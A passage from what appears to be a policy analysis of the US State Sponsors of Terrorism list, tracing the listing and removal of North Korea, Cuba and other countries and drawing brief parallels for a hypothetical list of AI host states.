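| Verification rules | A protocol that all six parties had adopted | A joint document and other understandings with North Korea |
| Samples | Inspectors collect them and take them away | An agreement on "sampling", which North Korea soon disputed |
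| Verification work | Under way before the rescission | A review of 18,000 pages of Yongbyon records |

State Department spokesman Sean McCormack said the package included every element of verification the United States had sought. The Arms Control Association pointed out that Washington's July proposal had not made access depend on consent. A reporter at the briefing noted that the declared facilities did not include North Korea's nuclear test site, so North Korea could keep inspectors out of it.

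The six parties met in Beijing in December to turn the understandings into a protocol but could not agree on sampling. North Korea suspended the disablement that month. It had its own grievances, since the other parties had not delivered all the promised fuel, and Kim's apparent stroke may have complicated its decisions. It launched a long-range rocket in April 2009 and tested a second nuclear device in May.

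### Japan and Congress

North Korea's removal from the list took away Japan's main leverage over the abductions of Japanese citizens. In 2007 Rice told Prime Minister Shinzo Abe that the law did not oblige the United States to link the abductions to the list, and by the end of that year the administration had dropped them as a condition for removal. A league of 203 members of Japan's parliament urged Washington not to make concessions on the abductions, and Prime Minister Taro Aso expressed dissatisfaction when Rice went ahead with the removal. Rice was right about the law, but Washington had chosen to link the abductions to the list and had let the families of the missing rely on that link.

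Members of Congress tried to set conditions for removing North Korea from the list. Representative Ileana Ros-Lehtinen introduced a bill to keep it listed until it stopped spreading nuclear and missile technology, arming terrorist groups and counterfeiting American currency. North Korea would also have had to release abducted Japanese citizens, South Korean prisoners from the Korean War, and Kim Dong-shik, a pastor its agents had kidnapped in China in 2000. Senator Sam Brownback proposed similar benchmarks in a nonbinding resolution, and Representative Brad Sherman introduced another bill. None of these measures, which would have added still more unrelated demands to a finding about terrorism, passed.

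### The debate over relisting

Once the nuclear agreement had failed, many in Congress wanted North Korea back on the list. State Department spokesman Philip Crowley replied in 2009 that nuclear and missile tests did not meet the legal definition of terrorism. In March 2010 a torpedo sank the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and a multinational investigation blamed a North Korean submarine. Crowley said that one state's military had attacked another's, which violated the Korean armistice but was not terrorism.

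The hacking of Sony Pictures in November 2014 raised the question of whether a cyberattack can count as terrorism. Hackers disabled the company's systems, destroyed data and published its emails. Anonymous messages later threatened attacks like those of September 2001 on cinemas showing *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about the assassination of Kim Jong-un. The FBI blamed North Korea for the intrusion. President Obama called the hack cybervandalism but ordered a review of whether to relist North Korea (Lederman, 2014, *US mulls putting North Korea back on terrorism sponsors list*). *Put North Korea Back on the Terrorist List* (Klingner, 2014) argued that the hack was international terrorism because its purpose was to coerce or intimidate the population. The Congressional Research Service noted that the listing statutes don't define terrorism, so a Secretary of State could include cyberattacks,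 but that Congress seems to have had physical violence in mind. A broad reading could also reach China, five of whose military hackers the United States had indicted that May. The annual report law supports the narrow reading because it defines terrorism as violence, and destroying data is hard to describe that way. The threats against cinemas come closer, but a threat is not an attack, and one episode is not the repeated support that listing requires. A list for AI host states would need to settle whether cyberattacks count, because an AI system could do much of its damage through computer networks.

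Advocates of relisting also objected to how far back the department looked. The Congressional Research Service reported that the department considered only the previous six months when deciding whether to list a government. freekorea.us' *Does the State Department think there's a six-month statute of limitations* (2015) called this a serious legal error. The statute's text seems to support the objection, because it mentions six months only in the conditions for removal. If the department did apply such a window, it made relisting a former sponsor much harder than Congress had intended.

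### Relisting in 2017

In section 324 of a 2017 sanctions law, Congress ordered the Secretary of State to report by 31 October on whether North Korea met the criteria for designation. Secretary Rex Tillerson missed the deadline but signed a new designation on 17 November.

The Week's *Why Cuba and 3 other countries are on the State Sponsors of Terrorism list* traces the decision to relist North Korea to the killing of Kim Jong-nam, Kim Jong-un's half-brother. He died in February 2017 after two women smeared a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur's airport. When President Trump announced the relisting, he accused North Korea of repeatedly supporting terrorism, including through assassinations abroad. The killing fits the definition in the annual report law well, because clandestine agents attacked a civilian in another country for political reasons. The relisting came nine months after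 the killing, so Tillerson evidently did not consider himself bound by a six-month window.

Trump also spoke of Otto Warmbier, an American student whom North Korea had imprisoned and sent home in a coma in June 2017, days before he died. In *North Korea Has Won the Title*, a House speech that October, Poe (2017) had put Warmbier first among the reasons for relisting. The case mattered politically, but it was less clearly a legal ground, because a state's abuse of a prisoner in its own custody, though a grave crime, is not obviously support for international terrorism. The timing suggests that the nuclear dispute also mattered, since North Korea had carried out its largest nuclear test in September.

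The relisting had little effect on trade. The Congressional Research Service had predicted this in 2015, noting that the United States and North Korea had almost no trade with each other. After 2008 the Commerce Department had kept North Korea in its most restricted categories, and Congress had continued to ban direct aid. In 2017 the UN Security Council also banned North Korean exports of coal, seafood and textiles. The few American organisations with offices in Pyongyang, such as the Associated Press, faced a new licence requirement.

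Relisting had its larger legal effect in the courts. It let Warmbier's parents sue North Korea under the terrorism exception to sovereign immunity, and a judge awarded them about $501 million in 2018. Victims of the attacks of 7 October 2023 also needed the relisting to use the exception against North Korea.

Trump met Kim Jong-un in Singapore seven months after relisting North Korea, although analysts had warned that relisting would obstruct diplomacy without adding leverage. He did not remove the country from the list at the summit or afterwards.

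### Paying for one promise with another list

The 2008 removal is defensible. The United States gave up little by granting it, and North Korea had sought it for most of a decade. In return, according to the Bush administration, North Korea completed 8 of the 11 steps for disabling Yongbyon and removed about half the fuel rods from the reactor. It also made no new plutonium while the plant was shut. The nuclear sanctions stayed in place, and the State Department already believed that North Korea was not sponsoring attacks.

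The concession's weakness was that Washington could not easily reverse it. North Korea could restart Yongbyon whenever it liked, and did so in 2009. The Secretary of State could relist the country only by finding that it had repeatedly supported terrorism, and the State Department did not count a broken promise about inspections or a nuclear test as evidence of that. North Korea therefore stayed off the list for nine years despite breaking the nuclear agreement.

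By removing North Korea, the United States also gave up leverage over the conduct the list was meant to stop. In 2009 several governments intercepted North Korean weapons bound for Iran, including 35 tons on a cargo plane in Bangkok, and Israeli and Western officials believed many were for Hezbollah and Hamas. Reports of such dealings predate 2008 by years, so the removal probably did not cause them, but American negotiators could no longer offer removal in exchange for ending them.

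A President who took an AI host state off the list in return for a trade deal or a military base would run the same risk. If the host broke the deal, he could relist it only by finding that its AI work again met the trigger. Penalties that he could suspend, and that returned automatically after a breach, would suit such a deal better, but the terrorism statutes allow only case-by-case exceptions or full rescission.

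## Cuba: listed and delisted by successive administrations

After the nuclear deal with North Korea failed, the State Department interpreted the criterion for listing narrowly, and North Korea stayed off the list for nine years. Successive administrations have interpreted the same criterion in opposite ways for Cuba.

| Date | Decision | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 1982 | The Reagan administration lists Cuba | Training, money and safe haven for guerrillas and terrorists |
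| 29 May 2015 | The Obama administration removes it | No support for six months, and assurances for the future |
| 12 January 2021 | The first Trump administration relists it | Safe harbour for Colombian guerrilla leaders and American fugitives |
| 14 January 2025 | President Biden certifies Cuba for removal | No support for six months, and assurances for the future |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump withdraws the certification | None specific to Cuba |

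### From arming guerrillas to housing them

The United States first designated Cuba a state sponsor of terrorism on 1 March 1982, according to the U.S. State Department's *Rescission of Determination Regarding Cuba* (2015), within weeks of removing Iraq from the list. The department later explained in its *Country Report on Terrorism 2021* that Cuba had spent years training, financing, advising and sheltering guerrillas and terrorists. Few people dispute that this was true in 1982, when Cuba was arming and training left-wing movements in Latin America and Africa.

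In 1992 Fidel Castro said that Cuba's support for insurgents abroad was a thing of the past, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cuba and the State Sponsors of Terrorism List* (2006). His claim was more credible because Cuba had just lost its Soviet subsidies, and the American charges changed too. By 2001 the State Department objected mainly to the people Cuba let live there. The Lexington Institute's *Cuba, the Terrorism List, and What the United States Should Do* gives the department's three grounds for the listing at that time: Cuba sheltered fugitives from American justice, it sheltered members of the Basque separatist group ETA, and it had ties to other listed states and to Colombian guerrillas who kept a presence on the island.

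Cuba stayed on the list for another 14 years. On 17 December 2014 President Obama announced that he would restore diplomatic relations and ordered a review of the listing. Secretary of State John Kerry had six months for the review but finished it on 8 April, according to *Rescission of Cuba as a State Sponsor of Terrorism* (Rathke, 2015). Obama used the route that requires six months without support for terrorism, and certified Cuba to Congress on 14 April. Congress did not try to block the removal, and Kerry rescinded the designation when the 45-day notice period ended. The State Department said that its other disagreements with Cuba "fall outside the criteria" (PBS, 2015). That reading of the law is correct, but Washington treated Sudan in the opposite way.

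The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cuba and the Terrorism List* (2015) objected that the State Department had justified the listing year after year, and asked why Kerry had not said in 2013 or 2014 that Cuba did not belong on the list. The law does not require anyone to renew a designation, so the 1982 finding stood until a President chose to reopen it. This explains Kerry's silence but does not fully excuse it. Cuba's conduct had not changed much either. An earlier department report had counted Cuba's shelter for members of the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) against it, while the report for 2014 gave Cuba credit for hosting the FARC's peace talks with the Colombian government.

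### The case for relisting

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced Cuba's return to the list on 11 January 2021 and signed the finding the next day, eight days before President Trump left office. The U.S. State Department's *Republic of Cuba Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism (SST)* (2021) appeared in the Federal Register on 22 January, after Biden had become President. The notice has one sentence stating the finding and one giving instructions, and it gives no reasons for the designation.

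The notice also seems to have been drafted in a hurry. It relies on section 6(j) of the Export Administration Act, which Congress had repealed in 2018. For the arms ban, it cites the subsection on removing countries instead of the one on listing them, perhaps because the drafter adapted Kerry's rescission notice. The errors probably made no practical difference, since the notice also invoked the aid statute, and a finding under that statute carries over to dual-use exports. But no court or committee had to approve the notice before it took effect, so nobody outside the department had a chance to correct it.

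The reasons came in a press statement by Pompeo (2021), in *U.S. Announces Designation of Cuba as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*. He said that Cuba had supported terrorism by "granting safe harbor to terrorists" and had for decades "fed, housed, and provided medical care for murderers, bombmakers, and hijackers". He made two specific charges:

- Cuba had refused Colombia's requests to extradite ten leaders of the National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla group that the United States designates as terrorist. They had come to Havana for peace talks. In January 2019 the ELN bombed a police academy in Bogotá and killed 22 people.
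- Cuba sheltered Americans wanted for or convicted of political violence. Pompeo named Joanne Chesimard, convicted of murdering a New Jersey state trooper in 1973, Ishmael LaBeet, convicted of killing eight people in the US Virgin Islands in 1972, and Charles Lee Hill, charged with killing a New Mexico policeman in 1971.

Pompeo added that Cuba had broken its 2015 commitment to stop supporting terrorism. He also accused it of propping up Venezuela's government and backing the ELN and FARC dissidents there, but presented these accusations as separate from the basis for the listing. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended the decision on the same two grounds and noted that the ELN was still kidnapping Colombians and trafficking drugs while its leaders lived in Havana.

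### Testing the two grounds

The Bogotá bombing probably counts as international terrorism, even though Colombians carried it out in Colombia, because one of the dead was an Ecuadorian cadet. It is harder to argue that Cuba supported the attack, as designation requires. Pompeo did not claim that Cuba had helped with it or that the men in Havana had planned it. He faulted Cuba for letting them stay afterwards.

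Cuba had a reason to refuse extradition. The U.S. State Department acknowledged in its *Country Reports on Terrorism 2020* that, when the talks were set up, Colombia had signed protocols promising the ELN's negotiators safe passage home if the talks failed. After the bombing, a new Colombian president demanded their arrest. If Cuba had handed them over, it would have broken the terms under which it hosted the talks, and few armed groups would have negotiated there again.

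The government's best reply is that the protocols promised the ELN's leaders only a journey home. They instead stayed in Havana for years while their organisation went on attacking people, and a group benefits from being able to house its leaders safely abroad. If "support" includes lodging, Cuba knowingly provided it. The statutes do not rule out this reading, but it is looser than the sanctuary rule that lapsed in 2018, which covered territory used for training, financing, recruitment or transit. Pompeo alleged none of these uses. His finding therefore shows that a Secretary can list a government for hosting without an express sanctuary rule, and with less proof than that rule would have required. A law on AI host states that left "support" undefined would give officials the same freedom.

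The charge about fugitives is weaker. Chesimard, an American, was convicted of killing an American in New Jersey, which is not international terrorism on any ordinary reading. LaBeet and Hill have a closer connection to international terrorism because both reached Cuba on hijacked airliners, Hill in 1971 and LaBeet in 1984. But Cuba took them in after the hijackings, decades before Obama's certification in 2015. The department's position was that Cuba had repeatedly supported terrorism since that certification, so it must have counted continued shelter as new support. On that view, any government that refuses to extradite an old hijacker is sponsoring terrorism. In 2011 Portugal refused to return George Wright, a convicted murderer who had helped hijack an American airliner in 1972, but Portugal has never been on the list.

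The fugitives matter more in Congress than their legal importance suggests. A 2015 House resolution called for the return of all of them, believed to number more than 70, according to the Congressional Research Service. Chesimard died in Havana in September 2025.

### The "not cooperating fully" list

The United States keeps a second terrorism list, of countries "not cooperating fully" with American efforts against terrorism. Section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act requires the executive to certify these countries to Congress by 15 May each year, and they cannot buy American arms in the following fiscal year. The certification lapses unless the executive renews it.

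Cuba came off this second list in 2015 as well. Pompeo put it back in May 2020 because it had refused the ELN extraditions. This was the State Department's first such certification of Cuba in five years. Eight months later he cited the same refusal as a ground for listing Cuba as a sponsor. The Biden administration renewed the annual certification three times. In August 2022 Colombia's new president, Gustavo Petro, reopened talks with the ELN and suspended the arrest warrants. Cuba resumed law enforcement contacts with the FBI in 2023. In May 2024 the State Department left Cuba out of the certification, as CounterVortex's *US returns Cuba to 'state sponsors of terrorism' list* reported, but kept it on the list of state sponsors.

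Dropping Cuba from the annual certification while keeping it on the main list was not a legal contradiction, because a government could in principle cooperate with the FBI and still finance terrorists elsewhere. But both listings had rested largely on Cuba's refusal to extradite. If that refusal no longer showed poor cooperation, it could hardly show support for terrorism, which is the graver charge. The difference was procedural, since officials could drop Cuba from the certification just by leaving out its name, whereas taking it off the main list required the President to send Congress a report, wait 45 days and defend the decision in an election year.

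Syria was in the same position two years later. The U.S. State Department's *Determination and Certification of Countries Not Cooperating Fully with Antiterrorism Efforts* (2026), which Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed on 7 May, names Cuba, North Korea, Iran and Venezuela. It omits Syria, which remained a listed state sponsor until August. In both cases the annual finding changed with current policy sooner than the permanent designation did.

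An AI designation that expired every year would force officials to review the facts, but it would not stop them from judging those facts politically. Rubio returned Cuba to the second list in May 2025, citing its refusal to discuss the fugitives, although they had been in Cuba all along. The 2026 determination gives no reasons for listing any of its four countries.

### Six days in January 2025

Biden certified Cuba for removal on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The same day, Cuba promised to release 553 prisoners after talks with the Catholic Church. Like Sudan's removal, the certification therefore came alongside a concession that the legal test does not mention. The 45-day wait would have ended on 28 February, but Trump withdrew the certification on 20 January in an order that revoked dozens of Biden's decisions, and Cuba never left the list.

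Pompeo had listed Cuba just as late in a term, but his decision lasted because a listing has no waiting period. A departing administration can therefore add a country in its last week but cannot remove one by the six-month route. Biden would have had to notify Congress by early December 2024 for the removal to take effect under him, and even then Rubio could have relisted Cuba with a signature. A government therefore has little reason to make concessions to an American president near the end of a term.

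### The dispute in 2026

In May 2026 Rubio called Cuba "one of the leading sponsors of terrorism in the entire region". The most detailed reply is Just Security's *The Pretext Behind the Trump Administration Labeling Cuba a State Sponsor* (2026). From 2008 to 2018 its writer ran the State Department office that handled these designations. That experience makes the writer more credible, but the office kept Cuba on the list for seven years after the conduct at issue had, by the writer's account, stopped.

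The article responds to Rubio's charges one at a time. Colombia had asked for the ELN negotiators to be in Havana. Sheltering fugitives is a serious grievance, but it does not give a terrorist organisation a base for operations. Many countries that are not on the list are friendly with Iran, Russia and China. The United States had itself revoked the FARC's terrorist designation in November 2021, because the group had disbanded under the 2016 peace agreement. The roughly 300 drones that Cuba had reportedly bought from Russia and Iran were ordinary arms purchases by a state.

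The case against listing Cuba is mostly persuasive, but it oversimplifies in places. When Washington removed the FARC from its list of foreign terrorist organizations in 2021, it added two dissident groups that had rejected the peace deal, and Pompeo had accused Cuba of supporting FARC dissidents. Colombia also reinstated arrest warrants for ELN leaders in January 2025, after a wave of ELN killings near the Venezuelan border ended peace talks. Cuba does little compared with Iran, which arms and directs militias across the Middle East, but the statute does not rank sponsors, so a minor one would still qualify. Even so, nobody has publicly identified a terrorist attack since 2015 that Cuba helped anyone carry out.

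Cuba makes much the same argument in harsher terms. According to Portal Cuba's *Canciller Bruno Rodríguez* (2026), Foreign Minister Bruno Rodríguez said after Rubio's Senate testimony in June that Rubio had been unable to justify the listing and that its purpose was to strangle Cuba's economy and prepare a military intervention.

Just Security also describes the label as preparation for force. Officials repeatedly called Iran the world's leading state sponsor of terrorism before American strikes in February 2026, and designated Venezuelan groups as terrorist before the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in January. The label can make a war easier to defend in public, but it does not cause one by itself. The listing statutes do not authorise military action, and Iran had been on the list for more than 40 years before American bombers struck its territory.

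Rubio added a new charge against Cuba on 15 October, when he announced sanctions on Banco Internacional de Comercio, a Cuban state bank, for serving Iran's Karafarin Bank since at least 2022, according to The National's *Marco Rubio accuses Cuba of helping Iran and other 'malign actors'* (2026). He called Cuba an outpost for "malign actors and terror groups". Helping another listed state is a more promising ground for listing than the fugitives, but Rubio would still have to connect the payments to terrorism, because the Treasury had sanctioned Karafarin in a measure against Iran's whole financial sector.

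Cuba was still on the list at the start of December. Its talks with the United States, which Havana had confirmed in March, had stalled. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Ask Cuba to Free 200+ Prisoners* (2026) reported that two Democratic members of the House had asked Cuba to free more than 200 political prisoners to restart the talks. It also reported that Trump had told a rally in October that "we'll take care of Cuba on our way back from Iran".

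### Banks and visas

Some of the listing's effects go beyond the penalties in the three statutes. Banks may refuse business that the law allows, a practice known as overcompliance. From early 2014 until May 2015, Cuba's diplomatic mission in Washington had no bank, although the State Department wanted it to have one. A small Florida bank opened an account for the mission only after Obama announced Cuba's removal from the list. The profit on such an account is small, and one mistake can lead to a large fine.

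In a note reprinted with Pompeo's statement, Baker McKenzie warned that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, might ask companies listed on American stock exchanges about undisclosed dealings with Cuba. Banks have stayed wary even though Cuba scores well on international standards against money laundering.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the refusals. President Miguel Díaz-Canel said in November 2026 that 34 international banks had stopped dealing with Cuba under American pressure, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba's Leader Says US Embargo Costs Lives* (2026). He has an interest in blaming the United States, and his figure covers American pressure in general, of which the list is only one part.

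Citizens of about 40 countries, most of them European, can visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visa. In December 2015, after the terrorist attacks in Paris, Congress withdrew this privilege from people who had recently been in Iraq, Syria or any country on the list. Cuba was off the list at the time, but the law applied to it automatically once Pompeo relisted it, and the rule now covers anyone who has been there since 12 January 2021. A German who has been on holiday in Cuba must therefore apply for a visa, pay a fee and usually attend an interview before visiting the United States.

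Congress wrote the rule to screen travellers, but it also penalises Cuban tourism, one of the country's main sources of foreign currency. It has probably discouraged some Europeans from visiting, but the pandemic and long power cuts also kept visitors away, so its share of the decline in tourism is uncertain. For an AI host state with a busy commercial centre, the same rule could do more harm than losing American aid, because foreign engineers and investors who visited would lose visa-free entry to the United States.

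### The embargo underneath

The United States has kept a trade embargo on Cuba since 1962, and Congress wrote it into law in 1996. Most of the list's penalties therefore duplicate the embargo. When Cuba left the list in 2015, DW's *US removes Cuba from terror-sponsors list* (2015) reported that the bans on aid, arms and dual-use goods stayed in place under other sanctions. The Commerce Department's rule that July, summarised in American University's *Cuba Archive*, dropped the terrorism licence requirements but still required a licence for every controlled item unless an exception applied. The relisting also changed little. The stricter 10 percent threshold for foreign-made goods with American components normally follows from listing, but the Trump administration had already applied it to Cuba in October 2019.

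Cuba was off the list from 2015 to 2021. Any change in its economy over those years could have come from changes to travel and trade rules rather than from delisting, since Obama was easing those rules at the start of the period and Trump was tightening them by the end.

In May 2026 Trump created another sanctions programme, which exposes foreign companies to a freeze on their American assets if they operate in certain parts of the Cuban economy. It has covered nine sectors since 5 November, including finance, energy and technology, according to Diaz Trade Law's *OFAC Extends Cuba Sector Sanctions Risk To Electronics, Manufacturing, Marine, And Technology* (2026). This gives European banks a stronger reason to avoid Cuba than the terrorism list ever did. The listing now adds only the visa rule, the exposure to lawsuits and the ban on financial transactions with the government. The other penalties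 would also affect a wealthy AI host state that was not under an embargo, so Cuba's experience is a poor guide to how much designation would harm it.

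## Countries left off the list and what decides a listing

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo relisted Cuba in 2021 for housing guerrilla leaders and long-time fugitives. Pakistan backed militants in Kashmir for years, and the Taliban sheltered Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan while al-Qaeda prepared the attacks of September 2001, yet no Secretary has listed either country. The law permits this, as Crisis Group (2022) pointed out in *Why the U.S. Should Not Designate Russia as a State Sponsor*, because the Secretary has no duty to designate every government that meets the criteria, or even to pick the most serious sponsors.

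### Pakistan and the threat of listing

On 10 May 1992 Secretary of State James Baker wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, that the United States might list Pakistan unless it stopped supporting terrorism in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Sharif at first ignored the letter, according to a book by Hussain Haqqani, an aide to Sharif who later became ambassador to Washington. Millennium Post's *Sharif asked ISI to resume covert ops in Kashmir in ‘92* reports Haqqani's account.

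The administration of George H. W. Bush formally considered listing Pakistan in December 1992 but left the decision to its successor. In January 1993 the State Department announced a continuing review. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan Says Clinton Sent It an Ultimatum Over Terrorism*, Pakistan's foreign secretary said that President-elect Bill Clinton had given his country four to six months to show that it was not backing separatists in Kashmir and Punjab.

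Pakistan reacted within weeks by ordering the Afghan mujahideen, the guerrillas who had fought the Soviet army, to close their offices. Peed's Duke Law Journal study *Blacklisting as Foreign Policy* (2005) treats this as evidence that a formal warning can work. It also links the warning to Pakistan's costly peacekeeping in Somalia and its help in arresting Ramzi Yousef, who had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. Those links are weaker, because Pakistani troops had reached Somalia before December 1992 and the arrest came only in 1995.

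In April 1993 the director of the CIA, James Woolsey, told a Senate committee that Pakistan and Sudan were both "on the brink" of being listed, according to Indian Defence Review's *Indian Efforts to secure US support*. That summer Secretary of State Warren Christopher listed Sudan but not Pakistan. In a letter of 21 July, which Hamilton (1993) put before the House in *Decision by Secretary Christopher on Pakistan*, the State Department called the Pakistan decision "a close and difficult question". The department said it did not list Pakistan because the country had adopted a policy of ending official support for terrorists in India and now appeared to be carrying it out. It promised another review by December. It also told Sharif that it expected Pakistan to stop private groups from giving terrorists support or sanctuary, which meant policing its territory as well as its own officials.

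The evidence was mixed even then. Officials had told The Independent that earlier warnings had reduced Pakistan's support for the militants but not ended it (*Pakistan warned it could be declared a 'terrorist state'*). Washington also had conflicting reports about whether Pakistan had been involved in the March 1993 Bombay bombings. A year later McCollum (1994), a Republican congressman, told the House that, according to recent reports, Pakistan had never stopped its aid. Robert Grenier, a CIA officer who worked on the review, testified long afterwards that it had nearly led to a listing (NDTV, *Pak Was Almost Placed On Formal List Of State Sponsored Terror*, 2016).

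The alliance with Pakistan may have tipped the decision. One member of Congress made that argument openly in the Congressional Record's *United States and Pakistan Relations* (1993), contrasting Pakistan's long friendship with the anti-American governments on the list. The statutes do not include friendship as a criterion. But the comparison with Sudan does not prove that the alliance decided the matter, because Pakistan had made a concession before its deadline, while Sudan expelled bin Laden only in 1996. According to the Clinton Library, the records that might settle the question are mostly closed.

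The reduction in support did not last. In 2000 the bipartisan National Commission on Terrorism, which Congress had created after the 1998 embassy bombings, found that Pakistan was giving several groups in Kashmir safe haven, transit and political support, according to a summary by the Congressional Research Service (2001). The threat had produced only a partial and temporary change, but it had required almost nothing of the United States, and Christopher could repeat it as long as he had not carried it out.

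### Afghanistan and the problem of recognition

The Taliban took Kabul in 1996 and soon controlled most of Afghanistan, where they sheltered bin Laden and supported training camps. The commission explained, in a passage included in the Middle East Forum's *Pursue a More Aggressive Strategy against Terrorism*, that the United States had not listed Afghanistan because it did not recognise the Taliban as the country's government. In its full report, *Countering the Changing Threat of International Terrorism*, the commission urged the Secretary to designate Afghanistan anyway and to apply every sanction that state sponsors face.

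The official reason has some basis in the statutes, which require a finding that the *government* of a country has supported terrorism. A Secretary who made that finding would have been calling the Taliban a government. The law on countries "not cooperating fully" refers only to countries, and the executive did list Afghanistan under it. Washington withheld recognition partly to punish the Taliban, yet this kept them off a list that carried heavier penalties.

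President Clinton imposed many of the same penalties on the Taliban without listing Afghanistan as a state sponsor of terrorism. In July 1999 he froze the Taliban's assets and banned most trade with the territory they held, and the UN Security Council added its own sanctions that autumn. A law on AI host states could avoid the same gap by covering whoever controls a territory, whether or not Washington recognises them.

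Afghanistan's omission mattered more in court, because relatives of people killed in September 2001 could not use the terrorism exception against it. Some instead sued Iraq, which they could do because it was on the list. In 2003, after two days of uncontested testimony, a New York judge found that Iraq had materially supported al-Qaeda in the attacks. Peed notes that the Bush administration had been unable to demonstrate any such link, and the 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that Iraq had cooperated with al-Qaeda in attacking the United States.

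The Taliban returned to power in 2021. In July 2022 an American strike killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, in Kabul, where the Taliban had been sheltering him. The U.S. State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2022* records the sheltering and notes that Washington had not decided whether to recognise any government in Afghanistan. Officials have relied on a listing of the Taliban as a group, not of Afghanistan as a state sponsor. In October 2024 a State Department spokesman told reporters that the Taliban remained a Specially Designated Global Terrorist organisation, according to Afghanistan International. Representative Nancy Mace had introduced a bill that July requiring the Secretary of State to list Afghanistan as a state sponsor, but Congress did not enact it. In March 2026 Secretary Marco Rubio placed Afghanistan on a separate list, for wrongful detention, Dawn reported.

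### Russia and the cost of listing a large economy

President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine began asking Washington to list Russia in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion. In July the Senate approved a nonbinding resolution that called on Secretary of State Antony Blinken to do so. On 5 September a reporter asked President Biden whether the United States should list Russia, and he answered "no", according to The Kyiv Independent.

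His press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, gave the reasons at a White House briefing the next day. She said a designation could obstruct aid deliveries inside Ukraine, scare companies away from a deal that had let more than a million tons of Ukrainian food leave through the Black Sea, and weaken both the coalition against Russia and Ukraine's position in any negotiation. She added that existing sanctions already had similar consequences to a listing, and she called the decision final.

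These arguments all concern consequences. Nobody at the briefing claimed that Russia had not supported terrorism. In Pakistan's case, the State Department had at least judged the country's conduct.

Advocates of listing Russia had a respectable factual case. They cited Russian support for separatists in eastern Ukraine since 2014, the Wagner Group's violence against civilians in Africa, and the poisoning of Russia's enemies abroad. The poisonings most closely match the definition of terrorism in the annual report law, as Kim Jong-nam's killing did in North Korea's case. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, but no Secretary of State listed Russia for it.

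Much of the other evidence concerned the conduct of a regular army at war. Crisis Group argued that American practice usually separates such conduct from terrorism, even when it breaks the laws of war, and that blurring the distinction would invite other governments to apply the same label to American forces. Its practical objections were stronger. A President who wanted to offer sanctions relief in a peace deal would first have to certify that Russia had given up whatever conduct the Secretary had cited. Americans with claims against Russia could also pursue its frozen assets, which Ukraine might need for reconstruction.

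Crisis Group also warned that President Vladimir Putin might take a listing as a call for his removal, since one of the two routes off the list requires new leadership. That argument is weaker, because the other route, which requires six months without support for terrorism, would have been open to him.

Russia's economy was far larger than that of any listed state, so listing it would also have harmed its neighbours and American allies that traded with it. Listing a wealthy AI host state would cause the same problem.

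### The eleven listings

Eight countries have been on the list, three of them twice. The table gives the main event before each decision, but that event was not always the cause.

| Country | On the list | Before the listing | Before the removal | Had support for terrorism changed by removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1979–1982 | Sheltered Palestinian armed groups | Iran was winning back territory in the war | Little |
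| Syria | 1979–2026 | Backed Palestinian armed groups | Rebels overthrew Assad | Yes, as Trump certified |
| Libya | 1979–2006 | Trained and financed militants | Lockerbie settlement; gave up weapons programmes | Yes, largely since about 1999 |
| South Yemen | 1979–1990 | Supported left-wing militants | Merged with North Yemen | The state ceased to exist |
| Cuba | 1982–2015 | Armed guerrillas in Latin America | Obama restored relations | Yes, since the early 1990s |
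| Iran | 1984– | Bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut | | |
| North Korea | 1988–2008 | Bombing of a South Korean airliner | Nuclear agreement | Mostly, though reports of aid to Hezbollah persisted |
| Iraq | 1990–2004 | Invaded Kuwait | American invasion | Yes, with the change of government |
| Sudan | 1993–2020 | Hosted foreign militants | Paid victims; opening to Israel | Yes, years earlier |
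| North Korea | 2017– | Killing of Kim Jong-nam; nuclear test | | |
| Cuba | 2021– | Refused to extradite Colombian guerrillas | | |

The United States listed Iran and North Korea, each within three months of a mass killing, as one might expect of such a list. Its second listings of Iraq and Cuba are harder to explain by conduct alone, since much of that conduct was old.

Iraq, removed in 1982, is the only clear case of a government leaving the list while it was still helping terrorists. In the other removals, except South Yemen's, support for terrorism had ended or greatly declined. But Libya stayed on the list for about seven years after that change, and Cuba for more than twenty. A change of conduct usually seems necessary for removal, but the date has depended on a war, a new government, a payment or a diplomatic bargain.

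Crisis Group observed in 2022 that the four countries then on the list had no formal diplomatic or commercial ties with the United States, and that very poor relations had preceded each listing. The first claim is overstated, since Cuba and the United States had reopened their embassies in 2015. The second only partly explains why the three countries were left off. The United States had reason to keep working with Pakistan, but its relations with the Taliban were hostile, and by 2022 so were its relations with Russia. In those two cases, recognition and the consequences of a break in relations seem to have mattered more than hostility. Support for terrorism makes a government eligible for listing, and the Secretary of State then weighs how a listing would harm US interests. Eleven listings are too few to tell how much each factor matters, especially since Iran, the most active sponsor, also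 has some of the worst relations with the United States.

### What scholars have found

Peed worked from statutes, court decisions and the history of particular listings, with no statistical test. His main finding is that Congress kept attaching new penalties to the list, which raised the diplomatic stakes of each decision, so Secretaries of State became more cautious and the list stopped changing. He calls the list both over- and underinclusive, because it kept hostile states that had stopped sponsoring terrorism and left out allies that still sponsored it. The list also became better known. Peed counted 99 news articles that mentioned it between 1985 and 1990, and 7,672 between 2000 and 2004.

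Peed's explanation is plausible but incomplete. It relies mainly on the 1996 law that opened listed states to lawsuits, but the list had already not changed since 1993. The list has also changed seven times since he wrote, even though the penalties have grown. His explanation fits additions best, because the only countries added since Sudan in 1993 had been listed before.

Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA counterterrorism official, reached a similar view in *Terrorism and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2001), on which Peed draws heavily. He called the list "the atomic bomb of counterterrorist diplomacy", too destructive for ordinary use. He also explained that removals are slow because a President suffers politically for any friendly gesture towards a government after years of denouncing it as a sponsor of terror.

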